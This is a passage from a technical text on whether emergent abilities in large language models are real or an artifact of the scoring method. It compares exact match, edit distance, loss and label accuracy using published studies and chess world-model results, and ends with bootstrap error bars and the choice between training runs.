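The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replies that these jumps in ability may come from the researcher's choice of score.

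Suppose a model with $N$ parameters gets each token of an answer right with probability $p(N)$, which rises smoothly with $N$. For an answer of $L$ tokens with independent errors:

$$\text{exact match} \approx p(N)^L \qquad\qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx L\,\bigl(1-p(N)\bigr)$$

With five tokens, raising the per-token accuracy $p$ from 50% to 70% to 90% lowers the average number of wrong tokens in equal steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while exact match rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The exact-match figures come from the independence prediction, applied to tokens instead of labels. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption isn't true.

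They tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which range from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. On longer answers, the exact-match score jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens that would have to change to make an answer correct, the improvement looked smooth. With more test questions, they also found that even the small models were sometimes exactly right, but too rarely for a small test to detect.

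They also checked BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That share would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those two scores anyway. But they also looked at tasks where the multiple-choice accuracy of Google's LaMDA models had jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they re-scored the models with the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

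This is good evidence that a jump in exact match doesn't by itself show a jump in the underlying ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, therefore advises researchers to try a continuous score and vary the prompts and question difficulty before they claim emergence.

### Is edit distance a better measure of progress?

A smooth curve is useful only if the score measures the right thing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487. The correct answer is 9724, so the model is off by 7,000, but the edit distance is only one token. Similarly, a predicted chess position that is missing only a king gets nearly full label accuracy because just one square is wrong.

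Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared scores on a task of unscrambling words. Exact match jumped with scale, while edit distance improved at first and then levelled off. Edit distance correlated poorly with exact match and hardly distinguished easy questions from hard ones, so researchers could not have used it to forecast when models would start to get whole words right. A score based on text similarity distinguished them better but also correlated poorly with exact match.

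Berti and colleagues also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues plot exact match. On a logarithmic axis, a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks smooth, but it is still a large gain between one model and the next. Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by a "jump". The gain may be predictable for someone who can measure tiny success rates in small models and still be abrupt for someone who needs correct answers.

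### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Other researchers have looked for abrupt changes that a threshold in the score could not produce. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models and compared them by training loss instead of size. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed at the 25% expected from guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb.

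The probability the models gave the correct option showed the same tipping point. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the tipping point it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving each option 25%.

However, performance climbed gradually after the tipping point, so this is more a bend in the curve than a jump. Each MMLU question also requires only one answer, so the result doesn't show how exact match behaves when small chances of error compound across many parts.

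Wu and Lo compared 56 models and also found that performance on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply with scale under a continuous score, though performance on a set of Persian questions did not. Before the rise, performance on easy questions improved and then worsened with scale, while performance on hard questions worsened and then improved. The two trends roughly cancelled, so the average stayed flat. An average over labels could hide opposite trends in the same way.

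*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) proposes a mechanism for a real jump in what a model learns. Gu and colleagues mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether models could reproduce the facts exactly. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the training data or less, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. The change also appeared in the validation loss, which is a continuous score. They think the jump occurs because a small model has limited capacity and reduces its total loss most by learning the web text. Models store the biographies only when the biographies are frequent enough or the model is large enough.

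Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested the dispute most directly in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each network size, they trained hundreds of networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

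To check that exact match had not created the two groups, they replaced it with a continuous counterpart. For each answer $x$ in a test set $X$, they took the penalty $\ell_i(x)$ on each token and kept only the largest:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\;\max_i\; \ell_i(x)$$

As with exact match, one bad token can spoil an answer, but this score changes gradually as the token improves. The networks still formed two groups, and the share that succeeded mostly grew gradually with size. A researcher who trains one network per size may therefore see a jump or a steady rise, depending on the seed.

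They found a similar split in a language model with 500 million parameters after resetting part of it 80 times and training it further. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, some versions scored near 0% on MMLU and others scored 25% or more. This difference was largely a matter of format, because the versions near 0% had not learned how to answer a multiple-choice question at all.

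Chess-World-Model has only one final network for each size and design, so the Transformer's abrupt improvement could be an accident of training. That seems unlikely, because Walker and Lyons first tried 108 training settings at each size, and the best network with 7.8 million parameters still had about 25 times the loss of the best with 18.1 million. But all of these runs used the same seed, so they don't rule out an accident.

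Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of thousands of models on public leaderboards, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But pooling so many different models could smooth out jumps that happen at different model sizes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures during training, but those measures describe the words a model uses, not its success at a task.

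*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers do not yet know which of the remaining jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

### When the scores rank models differently

Label accuracy and exact match can also rank two models differently. Besides the main networks, Walker and Lyons tested diagonal SLiCE, a simplified SLiCE in which the numbers in the running summary don't mix during an update. At the smallest size, it gets more labels right than the Transformer but fewer complete positions in all three tests.

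| Test games | Labels, diagonal SLiCE | Labels, Transformer | Positions, diagonal SLiCE | Positions, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 96.48% | 95.83% | 16.60% | 26.69% |
| Random, cut to human length | 92.25% | 87.56% | 9.82% | 12.38% |
| Random, full length | 87.33% | 85.39% | 2.09% | 2.63% |

The difference comes from how the errors cluster. In 1,000 human positions, diagonal SLiCE makes about 2,640 mistakes across 834 of them, or 3.2 per wrong position. The Transformer makes about 3,130 mistakes in only 733 positions, or 4.3 per wrong position. It is unclear why the errors cluster differently, because the published breakdown by component covers only the largest networks. Diagonal SLiCE may, for example, get one label wrong in most positions.

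The bounds on exact match show when such a reversal is impossible. Network 2 is certain to have the higher exact match if its lowest possible value exceeds the highest possible value for network 1:

$$1-K(1-A_2) > A_1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 1-A_2 < \frac{1-A_1}{K}$$

With 75 labels, network 2 must therefore make fewer than 1/75 as many mistakes as network 1 for label accuracy alone to show that it gets more positions entirely right. Of the Transformer's three increases in size, only the one with the 290-fold drop meets this condition.

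Three of the second-smallest networks reverse order between label accuracy and exact match on the full-length random games. SLiCE has the highest label accuracy (98.19%), followed by Mamba-3 (98.10%) and Gated DeltaNet (97.90%). On exact match, Gated DeltaNet leads with 36.15%, followed by Mamba-3 with 33.31% and SLiCE with 33.16%, although the last two are too close to separate. The choice of labels can also change a ranking, as the move counters did for the largest networks, but both scores here cover the same 75 labels.

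Replacing both scores with the loss would not solve the problem, because a few extremely confident mistakes can dominate the average loss. On the full-length random games, the second-smallest diagonal SLiCE has an average loss of about $4 \times 10^{17}$, compared with 36 for the smallest, but the larger model gets more labels right and more than six times as many complete positions. Walker and Lyons attribute the enormous losses to numerical instability in some of the games.

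### Where each score stops separating models

Label accuracy distinguishes models poorly when scores are near 100%. On human games, all eight of the larger main networks score 100.00% after rounding. Their exact match scores also differ little, ranging from 99.85% to 99.99%, but the share of entirely correct games varies more, from 97.3% to 99.8%.

Counting failures instead of successes makes such differences easier to see. Between the two largest Transformers, exact match rises by 0.1 percentage points, but the share of wrong positions falls by more than two thirds, from 0.14% to 0.04%. A harder test, such as the random games, also helps.

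When models rarely get a whole position right, exact match can't distinguish a poor model from a much better one. If the errors on 75 equally accurate labels are independent, a model with 80% label accuracy gets about one position in 19 million exactly right, and a model with 90% gets about one in 2,700. In a test of 1,000 positions, both would most likely score zero. After 500 turns of the random games, too, only label accuracy still separates the largest networks.

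Label accuracy is therefore more useful for tracking a weak model, as long as it is above what simple rules can achieve. Exact match becomes more useful once the model gets a fair share of states entirely right. A researcher who follows a model through both stages needs both scores, because exact match can stay at zero during years of progress, and label accuracy can round to 100% both before and after a large drop in errors.

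### Error bars when positions share a game

The 699,713 positions in the human test come from only 10,000 games. Errors cluster within games, so the results are less precise than they would be with the same number of unrelated positions.

The smallest Transformer has an exact match of 26.69%. If the positions were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.10 percentage points. The published margin, which accounts for the positions being grouped into games, is about 0.25 points. The positions therefore estimate the score only as precisely as about 126,000 independent ones would.

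The usual formula understates the margin of error more for better networks. The largest Transformer gets roughly 280 human positions wrong, but they all fall in 39 games, so its margin should reflect something closer to 39 separate failures than 280. The formula would give about 0.005 percentage points either way, while the published interval runs from 99.92% to 99.99%.

Walker and Lyons calculate their intervals with a bootstrap. They draw 10,000 games at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recompute the score from all positions in those games. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole games keeps related positions together. They publish these intervals for exact match and loss but not for label accuracy, which also needs them.

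When two networks are tested on the same games, a hard game tends to lower both scores. Comparing the networks within each draw removes much of this shared variation, so it can reveal a difference even when their separate intervals overlap. For example, the largest Gated DeltaNet gets 98.71% of positions right on the shortened random games, and a variant with a more restricted update gets 98.87%. Their separate intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.06 to 0.25 points in the variant's favour.

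These intervals leave out the variation between training runs, which on some tasks can be far larger than a fraction of a point. The two groups of networks that Zhao and colleagues found are an example. To support a claim that one design is better than another requires several training runs of each.

### Choosing between training runs

Researchers also need a score to decide which network to keep. For each of the 16 combinations of design and size, Walker and Lyons ranked their 108 training settings by loss on validation games after one pass through the data. The run with the lowest loss also had the best label accuracy in 9 of the 16 cases, but the best exact match score in only 5.

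It makes sense that the loss agrees more closely with label accuracy, because both ignore whether mistakes fall in the same position. Part of the disagreement may be noise. These comparisons used only 1,280 games, which would widen the smallest Transformer's margin of error on exact match to about 0.7 points. Walker and Lyons say the disagreements were between similar settings, so choosing by loss probably lowered exact match only slightly.

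They chose settings by the loss alone, except for the largest SLiCE. Its best setting became unstable in the longer final training, so they used the next best. A researcher who mainly wants complete states could reasonably choose by exact match instead, if it is well above zero and the validation set is large enough.

Picking the best run separately for each score would be a mistake because the reported label accuracy and exact match would describe two different networks. Readers could not use them to calculate how many labels are wrong in a typical wrong state.
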